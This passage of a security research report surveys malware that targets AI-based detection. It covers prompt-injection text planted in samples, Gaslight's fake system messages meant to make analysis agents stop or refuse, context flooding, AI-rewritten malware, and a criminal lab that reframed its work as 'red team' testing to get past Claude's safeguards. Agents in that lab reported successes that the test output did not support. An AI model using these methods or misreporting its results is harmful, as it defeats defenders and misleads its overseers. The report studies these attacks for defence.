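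UAC-0099 has put far more work into conventional evasion. ESET compared versions of MATCHBOIL from April 2024 to April 2026. The developers first renamed parts of the code with Unicode symbols, then later switched to .NET Reactor, a ready-made obfuscation tool. They also added sandbox checks over time. In other attacks, the group's malware looked for running analysis tools such as Wireshark, which records network traffic. Adding a comment takes almost no effort, so the group could have thought it worthwhile even if it expected the comment to fail nearly every time.

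### macOS.Gaslight

The third program attacks the analysis without mentioning a forbidden subject. According to SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), someone uploaded it to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and the researchers noticed it in early June through an update to XProtect, the malware blocker built into macOS. The program lets an operator control an infected Mac through Telegram and can steal browser data, command histories and a copy of the macOS password database.

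Gaslight contains 3.5 KB of text made up of 38 fabricated system messages. When an AI agent analyses malware, its model receives the output of each command in the next prompt, along with any error messages. The output and error messages are the model's only evidence of whether its tools are working.

Gaslight's messages are fake reports of expired tokens, exhausted memory, a full disk and repeated operation failures. The markers around them imitate those that analysis software uses to separate its own instructions from a sample's contents. A model that mistakes the messages for real ones may stop early or leave part of the program unread. Other messages are false warnings about injection vulnerabilities and static analysis results, which could lead the model to refuse to continue. SentinelLABS says the messages target the agent's perception rather than the sandbox it works in.

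Writing Gaslight's text required more knowledge of AI tools than writing a request to ignore previous instructions. The author had to know roughly how these tools format their prompts and which failures would make an agent give up. SentinelLABS found signs that a language model had written one of Gaslight's installation scripts, so the author may have learned this from using similar tools.

SentinelLABS has high confidence that Gaslight belongs to a cluster of Mac malware aligned with North Korea. The name of Apple's detection rule for the file comes from the BONZAI family, which SentinelLABS associates with North Korean activity. A related sample also matches a second Apple rule with the same association. The attribution is hard for outsiders to check because Apple's rule identifies Gaslight only by its hash, without showing which features of the code led Apple to place it in the BONZAI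 family.

SentinelLABS does not identify any victims. The uploaded file does not contain the program's settings, including the Telegram account and the encryption key, because the operator supplies them when the program runs. The researchers examined the file without running it, and for some functions they could establish only that the code was present. Gaslight is much closer to a finished tool than Skynet was, but there is no public evidence that anyone has used it in an attack.

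No static engine on VirusTotal detected Gaslight when SentinelLABS wrote its analysis. This does not show that the injected text worked, because static engines, whether they use signatures or a classifier, do not follow English instructions or interpret messages such as one about a full disk. VirusTotal displays the assessments of its AI tools separately, and SentinelLABS does not report their results for this file.

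There are more ordinary explanations for the lack of detections. Gaslight was a recent program with few known relatives, and engines often miss new malware until someone writes a pattern for it. Apple had identified the file but published only a hash, which does not help anyone recognise a modified copy. Gaslight also looks up some system functions only while running, so they do not appear in the list that a static engine normally inspects. FRUITSHELL also had no detections when it was new.

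To measure the text's effect, researchers would need to submit Gaslight to an AI-based product with and without the 38 messages, several times each, and compare the verdicts. The text probably makes the malware easier for static engines to detect, because an analyst can write a YARA rule for such a long and distinctive passage.

### The context-flooding package

ESET's article on GuardBreaker also describes an npm package that Socket had reported by September 2026. Its main JavaScript file repeats a short phrase of agreement, typical of chatbots, tens of thousands of times before a malicious script. The attacker apparently hoped the repetitions would fill the model's context window and leave no room for the script.

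The phrase is three words long, so 20,000 copies come to 60,000 words. The result depends mainly on how the surrounding software handles a file of this size. If it cuts off the end, the model receives only harmless filler and may return a clean verdict. If it rejects the file as too long, there is no verdict. Software that splits the file into chunks will eventually reach the script, but it must analyse the filler first. A model with a large enough context window can process the whole file at once.

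The Cisco Talos experiment showed that a long prompt can unintentionally cause an incomplete analysis. This package is an attempt to cause the same failure deliberately. It does not depend on the model accepting a claim or following an instruction, so training a model to ignore instructions in a sample would not help. However, a simple program can detect thousands of identical phrases without any AI.

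Socket describes the package as testing AI malware scanners and lists prompt injection, comments that trigger safety rules and obfuscated JavaScript among its other features. The package's author apparently did not rely on any single method. In its account, ESET does not name a suspect or report that the flooding stopped a scanner. It also suggests other tricks, such as awkwardly structured files that a tool would read only in part, but presents them as possibilities.

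### How the cases differ from those of 2025

| Case | Attribution | Known use | Evidence that the text worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet (2025) | Unknown author | None | Failed against both tested models |
| FRUITSHELL (2025) | Known author, unknown attackers | Google observed it in operations | The author's own claim |
| eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 (2025) | One npm account | Theft of developers' credentials | None |
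| Shai-Hulud sample on npm (2026) | TeamPCP or a copycat | Part of a criminal campaign | Blocked analysis in some of JFrog's tests |
| Hades (2026) | TeamPCP or a copycat | Infected packages on PyPI | OSV's claim, without a test |
| GuardBreaker (2026) | UAC-0099, Russia-aligned with medium confidence | Attack on a Ukrainian target | None |
| macOS.Gaslight (2026) | North Korea-aligned with high confidence | None reported | None |
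| Context-flooding package (2026) | None given by ESET | Published on npm | None given by ESET |

The clearest change is in who uses such text. In 2025, the only names attached to these programs were those of a penetration tester and an npm account called "hamburgerisland" (The Hacker News, 2025). In 2026, security companies found similar text in the tools of an established espionage group, in malware they link to North Korea, and in one of the year's largest attacks on code repositories. Part of this change could come from where researchers look. They examine the tools of known groups closely, and after the 2025 reports they had a reason to notice comments addressed to an AI.

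The malware has also become more serious. Koi Security called the theft code in the 2025 npm package "nothing special", and Skynet only displayed the data it collected. Hades steals credentials from many services and can spread between developers' computers, while Gaslight gives its operator lasting control of a Mac. None of these abilities depend on the text for AI readers.

Skill in writing the text has not risen in step with skill in writing malware. Gaslight's imitation of an agent's working environment is more sophisticated than anything from 2025, but GuardBreaker's comment is shorter and cruder than FRUITSHELL's, even though the group that used it had at least four years of experience. Attackers also have less need to be original. TeamPCP gave away its code, and Hades was widely publicized in June, when sites including Schneier on Security reprinted Socket's description of the comment.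 UAC-0099 could have taken the idea of a weapons request from that coverage, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The group could also have thought of it independently, since chatbots are widely known to refuse such requests.

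## Case reports: code rewritten with AI to look harmless

Malware authors can also use a language model to change how their code looks, without including any message to an AI. They may want a file that matches no known signature, or one that passes for ordinary business software. Three such cases attracted attention in 2025: PROMPTFLUX, a script that requests new versions of its own code from Google's Gemini; a phishing email with an attachment that a language model had probably obfuscated; and EvilAI, a group of working applications with hidden malicious functions. In 2026, researchers found a criminal test lab where AI agents tried evasion techniques against commercial security products.

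AI-written code may only save the attacker time, or defeat signatures in a product that contains no AI, so these cases are not necessarily attacks on AI detectors. A comment like FRUITSHELL's, however, is plainly meant for an AI.

### PROMPTFLUX

Google Threat Intelligence Group identified PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025. According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), the group's researchers found it while scanning VirusTotal uploads for code that contacts Gemini. PROMPTFLUX is a VBScript dropper, a program that puts other software on a computer. It opens a decoy installer to hide its activity and tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. Its file names resemble those that profit-seeking criminals use, but Google has not linked it to a known group.

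The unusual component is a module named "Thinking Robot", which periodically sends Gemini a fixed request for VBScript code that evades antivirus software. The request specifies a code-only reply so that the script can process it without human help. Another variant requests a rewrite of the whole script every hour.

Hourly rewriting would defeat detection by hash and probably many looser signatures. But each new version has to include the same decoy, Gemini access key and instructions for further rewriting. Antivirus vendors could search for these constant parts unless Gemini disguised them differently each time. The request also omits whether the last version escaped detection, so Gemini could not base its changes on what had worked. The malware's developer may have been gathering that information by hand, since Axios reports that updated versions kept appearing on VirusTotal, probably as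 tests.

There is no evidence that PROMPTFLUX's rewriting ever worked. In the samples that Google Threat Intelligence Group examined, the malware's author had disabled the function that would update the script and had limited the number of requests to Gemini. Google lists PROMPTFLUX as experimental and says that in its current state it cannot compromise a victim's device or network. Google's report does not describe a rewritten copy or a test of one against a detector. Google disabled the assets associated with the malware, and Google DeepMind used the findings to make Gemini better at refusing such requests. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group still described PROMPTFLUX as experimental.

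Many headlines suggested something more advanced. *Google Warns* (2025), from Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, announced that "New Malware Uses AI to Modify Itself at Runtime to Evade Detection". Digital Watch's *Google flags adaptive malware that rewrites itself with AI* called the malware experimental, but only below the headline. Decipher's *Google* (2025) had a more accurate headline, about attackers testing AI during malware execution.

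Google's own summary added to the confusion because it could lead readers to confuse two tools and conclude that self-rewriting malware had already attacked someone. It introduces PROMPTFLUX together with PROMPTSTEAL and describes such tools as obfuscating their own code, but the fact that PROMPTFLUX's self-rewriting function was disabled appears only much later. Russian military hackers did use PROMPTSTEAL against Ukrainian targets, but it uses a language model to write commands for collecting documents and system information, not to rewrite itself.

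Some specialists dismissed PROMPTFLUX altogether. *AI Autopsy* (O'Flaherty, 2025) quotes the security consultant Tony Gee, who relays the malware researcher Marcus Hutchins's argument that the malware does not work because Gemini does not know how to evade antivirus software. This is too sweeping a claim about language models, since Unit 42 has used one in a laboratory to rewrite malicious JavaScript until a classifier no longer flagged it. The argument is more convincing about this script, which gives Gemini no feedback.

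David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro makes a more practical objection in the same article. On a network where nobody uses Gemini, a connection to it is a clear warning sign, and Google can stop the malware by disabling its access keys. Google's researchers found PROMPTFLUX through its dependence on Gemini.

In *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026), Hutchins points out that malware has rewritten itself for decades and that vendors responded by detecting it by its behaviour instead of its appearance. Criminals can already buy tools that rewrite malware well, so he sees little reason for them to adopt a worse version that uses AI.

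### Generated components and decoy code

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described HONESTCUE, malware it had first observed in September 2025. HONESTCUE uses Gemini to write a missing component that downloads and runs further malware, rather than to rewrite its existing code. The component runs in memory, so there is no file on disk for a scanner to examine. The request looks harmless out of context, so Gemini is unlikely to refuse it. Google thinks one person or a small group was developing HONESTCUE as a proof of concept, partly because all the samples came from a single VirusTotal user.

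The May 2026 report from Google Threat Intelligence Group describes HONESTCUE as malware that requests VBScript code to modify itself. That description fits PROMPTFLUX and conflicts with the detailed analysis from February, so it is probably a mistake.

The same report covers CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two programs that Russia-linked intruders deployed against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain large amounts of inactive code, probably written by a language model, that makes them look like harmless administrative tools. LONGSTREAM, for instance, checks the computer's daylight saving status in 32 places.

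Such filler could slow down a human analyst, use up a language model's context window or mislead a classifier, as Skylight Cyber's inert text did in 2019. Google says only that the filler camouflages the malicious code, and it does not report testing the filler against any detector. CANFAIL's developer probably did not have a language model in mind, because comments in the source code mark the unused blocks, and a model could use those comments to identify what to ignore.

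### A phishing attachment disguised as a business chart

Microsoft's *AI vs. AI* (2025) describes a small phishing campaign that the company detected on 18 August 2025. The attackers sent emails from a small business's hijacked account, mainly to organisations in the United States. The attachment was named to look like a PDF but was an SVG file, an image format that can contain scripts. Opening it led to a web page with a CAPTCHA. A fake sign-in page would very likely have come next, but Microsoft blocked the campaign before its researchers could see it.

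The attackers began the file with code for an invisible chart of business results and encoded the harmful script as a long series of business terms, such as "revenue" and "shares". Someone glancing at the code could have mistaken it for part of a sales report.

The method was new to Microsoft's analysts, who suspected that the attacker had used AI. They asked Security Copilot, Microsoft's own language-model assistant, which considered AI authorship highly likely and gave five reasons:

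- long descriptive names with random endings
- an over-engineered structure
- generic comments in formal business language
- thorough but formulaic obfuscation
- technically correct elements that the attack did not need

This is reasonable evidence but far from proof, and Microsoft says only that the attackers "likely" used AI. Microsoft neither reports how often Security Copilot is wrong about authorship nor compares the file with code of known origin. Conventional obfuscation tools can also produce random endings and several layers of encoding. The analysts had a hypothesis before they consulted the model, and Cisco Talos found that a hint in the prompt can bias a model's assessment.

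Microsoft Defender for Office 365, which uses machine learning, blocked the emails based on signals that did not depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The sender and the visible recipient were the same, and the real targets were hidden. The file name was misleading, the link led to a domain already associated with phishing, and the page behind it tracked visitors in a suspicious way. The obfuscation itself was another signal.

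Microsoft argues that AI-written obfuscation can make detection easier because it leaves traces such as wordy names and redundant logic. Files from unrelated attackers can share a recognisable style if a language model wrote the disguise, which works against the aim of blending in with ordinary code. In this case, the style helped the analysts understand the file after it was blocked, but none of the five signs appears in Microsoft's list of signals that led to the detection.

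Researchers at the security company Expel have had similar experiences. Scholes reports that they find malicious scripts with comments full of emojis, and that Hutchins used such clues to identify the exact model behind a state-backed group's code. Hutchins also found that language models tend to generate the most common method of doing something malicious, which detectors recognize best.

These clues have limits. Legitimate programmers use the same models, so a product that blocked all AI-written code would block a lot of harmless software. Researchers are also most likely to notice attackers who leave emojis in their code. Attackers who tell the model to omit comments, or who delete them afterward, may never appear in case reports.

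### EvilAI

In September 2025, Trend Micro gave the name EvilAI to a set of malicious applications. They include a PDF editor, a recipe collection and JustAskJacky, a cartoon character who answers household questions. Trend Micro's *EvilAI Operators Use AI-Generated Code and Fake Apps for Far-Reaching Attacks* found that the applications generally work as advertised and often have valid digital signatures. In the background, they copy browser data and let the attackers run commands on the computer.

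Trend Micro says the attackers use language models to write clean, normal-looking code that static scanners do not flag, but it does not explain how it knows this. The payload it analyses in detail also does not fit that description, because it has meaningless variable names, encoded text and deliberately tangled logic. Attackers used all these methods long before language models could write code.

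G DATA (2025), a German security company, gives a better argument for AI authorship. Its researcher examined TamperedChef, the recipe application, and found orderly code with thorough comments, including accurate ones on the part that decodes hidden commands. Malware authors have no reason to explain their code to investigators, but language models add such comments by default. The researcher does not claim to be certain that a model wrote the code.

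TamperedChef went undetected on VirusTotal for six weeks. G DATA attributes this to the scanners there, which mostly rely on static analysis and mostly recognise malware that someone has seen before. Attackers used to get around such scanners with packers, which compress or encrypt a program to hide its contents, because writing new code took too much effort. Language models have made new code easier to write. If G DATA is right, TamperedChef escaped detection because its code was new, and new code written by a human would have had the same advantage. G DATA also warns that full antivirus products have behavioural and other checks that the scanners on VirusTotal lack.

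Palo Alto Networks' *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers the same file, with an identical hash, under the name Recipe Lister. According to the report, static detection failed at first because the file's digital signature made it look legitimate. The company's product flagged the file as suspicious because few of the customer's other programs had the same signer and the file's contents looked almost completely random. A sandbox analysis then confirmed that the file was malicious.

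Palo Alto Networks took the randomness as a sign of packing or encryption, but G DATA says that TamperedChef is not packed. Both could be right, since the file is an installer and installers usually compress the application inside. The companies also disagree about why scanners missed the file. Settling that would require scanning the same code with and without the signature, and neither company reports such a test.

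The file reached more than 50 of Palo Alto Networks' customer organisations. The company says that its product, which combines machine learning with behavioural checks and a sandbox, blocked every attempt to run it. This is the only published result for TamperedChef against a named product with an AI component, and it comes from the product's own vendor.

EvilAI is also a loose label. Unit 42 distinguishes at least three groups behind such applications, with the earliest activity in 2023, and has collected more than 4,000 samples. To avoid detection, the attackers rebuild their programs every few weeks with minor changes and leave the malicious functions dormant for weeks or months. Walton (2025) found in *The history of AppSuite* that the developers of several of the PDF applications had used at least 26 signing certificates over seven years, so their main disguise is older than ChatGPT.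 Walton considers this malware distinct from TamperedChef, although Trend Micro counts both as EvilAI.

Shetty reports in *TamperedChef serves bad ads with infostealers as the main course* that a PDF editor from the campaign had affected more than 100 systems belonging to customers of the security company Sophos before its response began. Trend Micro's figures from its first week of monitoring are less clear. They show 56 cases in Europe but 58 in France alone, and 29 in the Americas but 68 in the United States. The regional and country figures must measure different things, and Trend Micro does not explain what they are. None of these sources reports that an AI detector missed the malware.

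### The criminal test lab

In the final case, the attackers tested whether their disguises worked. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes a lab, discovered in 2026, for testing malware against endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which monitor activity on individual machines. An unfamiliar machine had appeared in a Sophos customer's account and set off alerts about malicious files in a test folder. Sophos links the work to ransomware and data theft. Its director of threat intelligence, Rafe Pilling, said in Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* that the group was active worldwide, but did not name it because investigations were continuing.

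The lab had one virtual machine with Sophos's EDR product, one with CrowdStrike's and a control with none. The attackers also developed malware to evade Microsoft's Windows Defender. They worked in Cursor, a programming tool with built-in AI, and set up several AI agents with different roles. One agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, set rules for the others. The agents' instructions were to read published security research, extract evasion techniques, prepare the lab, try each technique and report the result. The attackers called the project a "red team" framework, a term for authorised security testing. They probably did this to get around Claude's safeguards. Sophos has contacted Anthropic about its findings.

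The attackers produced nearly 80 modules to test more than 70 techniques. The agents' reports showed a high failure rate at first and almost universal success after several rounds of changes. However, Sophos found that the recorded test output did not necessarily support this. Pilling thinks hallucination, a language model's tendency to state false things, probably played a part.

A scoring error could have had the same effect. A module that fails to run triggers no alert, so an agent that counted the absence of alerts as success would record broken malware as undetectable. The attackers could have caught this by checking that each module worked on the control machine, but Sophos does not say whether they did. The alerts that exposed the lab show that Sophos's product detected at least some of the files.

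Sophos also plays down the agents' independence. People reviewed the results and directed the next steps, while AI mainly coordinated the work and sped up the experiments. Even so, the lab could test a new version on a detector and use the result to improve the next one, which PROMPTFLUX could not do.

### AI authorship and evasion of AI detectors

| Case | Evidence of AI's role | Apparent target of the disguise | Reported result |
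|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | The script contains a request to Gemini | Antivirus signatures | No evasion reported |
| HONESTCUE | The program contains a request to Gemini | Static analysis and network monitoring | No evasion reported |
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Explanatory comments and repetitive filler | Unclear | Used in Ukraine, no detector named |
| Phishing attachment | Security Copilot's assessment of the style | Casual readers and traditional defences | A product with machine learning blocked it |
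| EvilAI | Orderly, commented code in one application | Users and static scanners | Six weeks undetected on VirusTotal |
| Criminal test lab | Instructions for AI agents | Three named security products | Claims of success that the test output did not support |

Only the test lab gives much support to the claim that attackers were aiming at AI detectors. The attackers there chose specific products to defeat, and those products contain machine learning. Microsoft, for example, says the cloud-based models in Defender Antivirus block most new and unknown malware, so a new file would often have to get past a classifier. But the attackers wanted to defeat each product as a whole. They could not have told from a successful test whether they had misled a classifier, avoided a behavioural rule or found a gap in what the product monitors.

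Better evidence would be a record of an attacker checking a classifier's score after each change and keeping the versions that scored lower. Such a record would be equally useful whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Unit 42's JavaScript experiment worked this way, but none of the public reports on these cases describes a criminal doing it.

Attackers who use a language model to rewrite code so that it avoids signatures may also lower the score a classifier gives it, without meaning to. In *Vibe Coded Malware*, Roedig, Murphy and colleagues (2026) argue that such variants make static analysis less effective, while the malware's behaviour stays comparatively stable because it still has to steal data or spread through a network. The risk of accidental evasion is therefore greatest for classifiers that judge a file without running it.

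## Controlled tests against machine-learning classifiers

In many laboratory experiments, researchers have changed malware step by step to lower the scores classifiers give it. They choose both the malware and the detector, so they can measure the effect of each change. Most of their results are second-level evidence, meaning that a tested model was misled.

The results depend mainly on what the attacker knows and how many attempts they get. In a white-box test, the attacker can see inside the model and calculate which changes will lower the score. In a black-box test, the attacker can only submit files and see the model's output, which may be an exact score or just a verdict. Many researchers limit the number of submissions, called queries, because an attacker with unlimited queries can keep trying until something works.

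### Unit 42's JavaScript experiment

Unit 42's *Now You See Me, Now You Don't*, published in December 2024, describes an experiment in which a language model repeatedly rewrote malicious JavaScript to evade the company's own deep-learning classifier. The classifier scores scripts without running them.

The researchers wrote a set of prompts, each requesting one kind of superficial change, such as new variable names or extra code that does nothing. Their software applied every prompt to the script, scored the results with the classifier and kept the version with the lowest score. It then repeated the process with the remaining prompts until none were left.

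The attacker in this test sees the classifier's exact scores and needs no other knowledge of the model. Unit 42 states no query limit, but with n prompts the procedure has the classifier score at most n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 versions of a script. The report lists five kinds of change as examples, and five prompts would need at most 15 queries.

To make sure a low score did not come from a broken script, the researchers used a tool that simulates several paths a script could take and lists its actions, such as redirecting the browser or inserting content into a page. They discarded every version whose actions or network activity differed from the original's. The tool could still miss changes in behaviour outside the simulated paths.

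The researchers repeated the process on "a few hundred" malicious scripts, and the classifier's verdict changed from malicious to benign for 88% of them. One phishing script started with a score of almost 1, which three successive changes lowered to 0.998, 0.91 and then below 0.01. Thirteen vendors on VirusTotal had flagged the original script, but none flagged the final version, even four days later.

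It is unclear how much of this success is due to the language model. Unit 42 compared the model's rewritten code with that of a common obfuscation tool and found that the randomness of the model's text was closer to that of the original. But Unit 42 did not report how often the obfuscation tool's code would have misled the classifier if the same software had chosen the best result at each step.

In a separate experiment, Unit 42 used a language model to create 10,000 variants of phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier, and added them to the classifier's training data. The retrained classifier detected 10% more real malicious scripts from 2022 and later. Unit 42 does not give the detection rates before and after, so the increase could be ten percentage points or a tenth of the earlier rate. It also does not report the false-alarm rate or whether it attacked the retrained classifier again. The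 result therefore shows better detection of ordinary new malware, but does not show whether retraining made the classifier harder to evade by rewriting scripts.

### Attacker knowledge and query limits

Classifiers with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how well they resist the same attacker. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 detectors that examine Windows programs without running them. The attacks were black-box and made at most 500 queries per file. They overwrote parts of the file that Windows ignores or added content from harmless programs. After each round, they kept the most successful variants and combined them.

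The researchers gave each detector a robustness score between 0 and 1, based on how much altered malware it still caught as the changes grew larger. The best detector, a set of decision trees using features designed by human experts, scored 0.80. The lowest score was 0.01. One of the detectors with that score, a neural network that treats a program as a picture, had an F1 score of 0.97 on unaltered files (F1 combines missed malware and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect). A buyer could not have predicted this weakness from the detector's accuracy on unaltered files.

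A high robustness score can also depend on the choice of attack. The second-best detector in *EXE-Bench* scored 0.79, but because it reads only the first 100 KB of a file, much of the content the attacks added probably had no effect on it. An attacker who knew this could focus on those first 100 KB.

Vendors can make an attack harder by returning a verdict without a score. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps, using seven Android malware detectors. Their attack software first trains against a substitute classifier, which was trained on different data from the target's. It learns a general strategy for choosing changes to the malware and deciding when to query the classifier. It then uses that strategy on the real target, from which it receives only "malicious" or "benign". The attack succeeded 78.8% of the time on average.

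Transferring the evasion strategy from the substitute model to the target raised the success rate by 82%, in relative terms, over submitting files that had already evaded the substitute. Hiding a classifier's scores therefore gives limited protection if the attacker can build a reasonable substitute.

The largest gap between white-box and black-box results comes from *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026), which tested attacks on a Windows detector that regularly adapts to new malware. An attacker with full knowledge of the model always succeeded, while a black-box attacker who could see the model's scores and explored candidate changes in rounds of 40 succeeded 13% of the time.

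The attacker's knowledge of the classifier explains only part of this difference. The white-box attack changed the classifier's input features directly, possibly to values that no working program would produce. The black-box attack, like a real one, had to change Windows programs without breaking them.

### Whether the altered malware still works

Researchers sometimes mean different things when they say that a change preserves a program's behaviour. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) points out that an altered file may follow the format's rules but fail to run, or run without doing anything malicious. An attacker realistically succeeds only if the file keeps its full malicious function.

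Unit 42 compared behaviour before and after each change. McFadden and colleagues instead rely on only adding self-contained code from harmless apps, which should leave the malware intact if the added code does not interfere with it.

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, did not check whether their altered programs still worked. They used five public or academic attack tools designed to preserve a program's behaviour, but acknowledge that such tools sometimes produce faulty files. One tool returned the same output for different input files in more than 2,400 cases and returned the input unchanged in about 500. The researchers replaced these files, but other broken programs could remain in the dataset and inflate the evasion rate.

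### From one classifier to a layered product

Košťál and Jureček measured success against a well-known academic classifier trained on the 2018 EMBER dataset. The classifier detected 18,750 unmodified files in one malware collection, and the tools produced versions of 18,441 of them (98.35%) that it no longer flagged. In a second collection, the figure was 92.20%. The tools were black-box attackers and ran mostly with their default settings rather than a common query limit. Half of the set-ups could query this classifier directly.

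When the researchers submitted the files to VirusTotal, most of the ten leading antivirus products they had selected resisted the changes well. Some other products on the service were much more vulnerable.

The success against the EMBER classifier was partly due to how the researchers selected their files. They ran several tools on each piece of malware and, subject to limits on file size, kept the version with the lowest score from that same classifier. An attacker who cannot see a product's score cannot select files this way. The classifier was also already weak. It missed 57.9% of the first collection in unaltered form, while a newer classifier, trained on files from 2023 and 2024, detected 97.6%.

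An attack can also become too specialised. One of the tools, AMG, was trained to evade the EMBER classifier and succeeded with 53.84% of files. Against commercial antivirus products on VirusTotal, its success rate averaged only 2.31%, compared with 11.65% for a version that chose its changes at random. AMG had apparently learned to exploit weaknesses in EMBER that were of little use against other products.

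Commercial products are not always harder to mislead, however. Košťál and Jureček cite another tool, MalwareTotal, whose developers report success rates of 92.63% and 98.52% against two commercial products they do not name. Products may run on VirusTotal without some of their usual checks, so results there can make them look weaker than they are. Researchers from the security company Outflank evaded Microsoft Defender for Endpoint about 8% of the time in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*.

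Combining detection layers can make evasion less likely. Suppose an altered file gets past a classifier 90% of the time and past a set of signatures 25% of the time. If the two outcomes are independent, it gets past both only 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5% of the time. In practice they may not be independent, since a completely new program could avoid both for the same reason.

In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a layered detector that first compares each file with 236 signatures and a list of known harmless programs. A classifier then scores the remaining files without running them. If the score is uncertain, a second model judges the file's behavior in an emulator, which imitates a Windows computer. The researchers altered 700 malware samples, with at most 500 queries per attack.

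The study compared four attackers. The first knew nothing about the system and practised on a substitute classifier. The second knew the signatures, the third had a copy of the system's first classifier, and the fourth had both. In the most robust version of the system, signatures stopped about 75% of attacks by the two attackers who did not know them, but only about 25% of attacks by the two who did. Much of the protection therefore depended on keeping the signatures secret, which is difficult for a vendor because antivirus products often store signatures on customers' machines.

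The researchers attacked only the early layers, then tested the resulting files on the complete system. Emulating one program took about eight seconds, so 500 queries that all reached the emulator would have taken more than an hour per file. They also did not try to disguise the malware's behaviour from the last layer. A patient attacker with a copy of a product, like the criminals whose test lab Sophos discovered, could attack the complete system directly and disguise the malware's behaviour, so the study may overestimate how well such a system resists attack.

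The way a product combines its layers can also cancel out their advantage. The most robust version took at least four seconds per file on average, mainly because every harmless program that was not on the list had to go through the emulator. Faster versions used the first classifier's verdict when its confidence was high. The version that relied most on this shortcut treated any file with a score below about 0.04 as harmless without further analysis, so an attacker had to mislead only the first classifier. This version's behavioural model was also trained on only 3,373 reports, instead of 67,611, and stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it.

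Ponte and colleagues conclude that testing a single component can make a system look weaker than it is, because earlier layers can catch the altered file or disrupt the changes. It can also overstate the system's strength, because an attacker can concentrate on the few samples that every layer misses.

### Old malware and new malware

A test can hide a detector's weaknesses if its malware dates from the same period as the detector's training data. *EXE-Bench* used altered malware from that period and acknowledges that this favours the detectors, which are most confident about malware of that age.

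The detectors were also tested on unaltered programs from 2019 to 2022, although their training data ended in 2017. The F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.78 for the best detector and from 0.99 to 0.52 for MalConv, a widely studied neural network. Some of this drop may come from differences between the two collections other than age. Even so, new malware often starts with a lower detection score, so it needs fewer changes to evade detection, and some needs none.

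Old samples also favour commercial products, because vendors have had years to write signatures for them. An altered copy may still match one of those signatures, so a test on such copies can understate how often an attacker with new code would succeed. A test can overstate the success rate when the detector is older than the malware, as in parts of Košťál and Jureček's experiment, because an outdated classifier is unusually easy to mislead.

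*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset for testing detectors on more recent and more difficult malware. It contains information on more than 3.2 million files that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. A separate "challenge set" contains 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal detected at first. At least five unrelated products detected each of these files when it was scanned again a month or more later.

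The researchers trained a standard decision-tree classifier on the first 52 weeks of files and tested it on the last 12. Given a random malicious file and a random harmless one, it scored the malicious file higher 99.7% of the time. With malware from the challenge set, that figure fell to 95.4%, so the classifier scored the harmless file higher about 15 times as often.

The area under the precision-recall curve fell much more, from 0.997 on the ordinary test to 0.572 on the challenge test. This measure, on which a perfect score is 1, reflects both how much malware a classifier catches and how many of its alarms are correct. The two scores are not directly comparable because the ordinary test contained equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, while the challenge test had about 48 harmless files for every malicious one and so far more opportunities for false alarms. But the mix cannot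 explain the whole drop, because the classifier still scored 0.899 on a test of malware from families absent from the training data, where malicious files were even rarer.

These results do not measure deliberate evasion of AI. Nobody altered the challenge files for the test or queried the classifier, and it is unknown what the people who wrote them knew about any detector. Antivirus products may have missed the files simply because they were new.

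The test could also have been harder. Challenge files came from all 64 weeks of the collection, so the classifier had often trained on other malware from the same period or later. A product scanning a file on the day it first appeared would not have had that advantage. If no product had detected a file even at the later scan, Joyce and colleagues would have labelled it harmless, so the most successful evasive malware may be missing from the challenge set and present among the harmless files.

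### Retraining on evasive samples

A common defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter malware until it misleads their classifier, label it as malicious and train the classifier on it. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, compared one round of this with repeated rounds, in which the attack tool adapts to each new version of the classifier. The target was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The researchers assumed that the attacker had full access to it and reported the average number of queries per successful evasion rather than a fixed query limit.

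| Malware family | Evasion before retraining | After one round | After repeated rounds | Average queries before retraining | Average queries after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% | 16 | 932 |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% | 31 | 80 |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% | 16 | 60 |

One round of retraining protected the classifier against most altered Mokes files but hardly reduced evasion by DCRat, because the attack tool could find other changes that the new training data did not cover. Repeated rounds eventually covered nearly all the changes the tool could make.

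The near-perfect results come from a very small test. The researchers used 250 malicious files per family for the whole experiment, and the percentages fit test sets of about 50 files. If so, the 1.89% for Strab represents a single file, and the reported average of 3,118 queries after repeated rounds is also based on one file. The same attack tool produced both the training and test files, so the experiment does not show what would happen with a different tool.

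Other experiments suggest that training protects detectors much less under conditions it did not cover. McFadden and colleagues trained Android detectors on their own new attack and reduced its success to below 17%, even when the attacker had full access. A detector trained on an older attack was more than five times as vulnerable to the new one. Protection also declined when the attacker could make kinds of changes that the defender had not used in training.

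Li and colleagues tested a white-box attack and a black-box attack, and found that adversarial training against one gave no protection against the other. Training against the white-box attack reduced its success rate from 100% to as little as 3.2%, and training against the black-box attack reduced its success rate from 13% to 5.1%. Also altering the older malware in the training data lowered the black-box figure to 3.2%, but this is a poor trade-off for most customers because training took 76.8 times as long and detection of ordinary malware fell by 32 to 44%.

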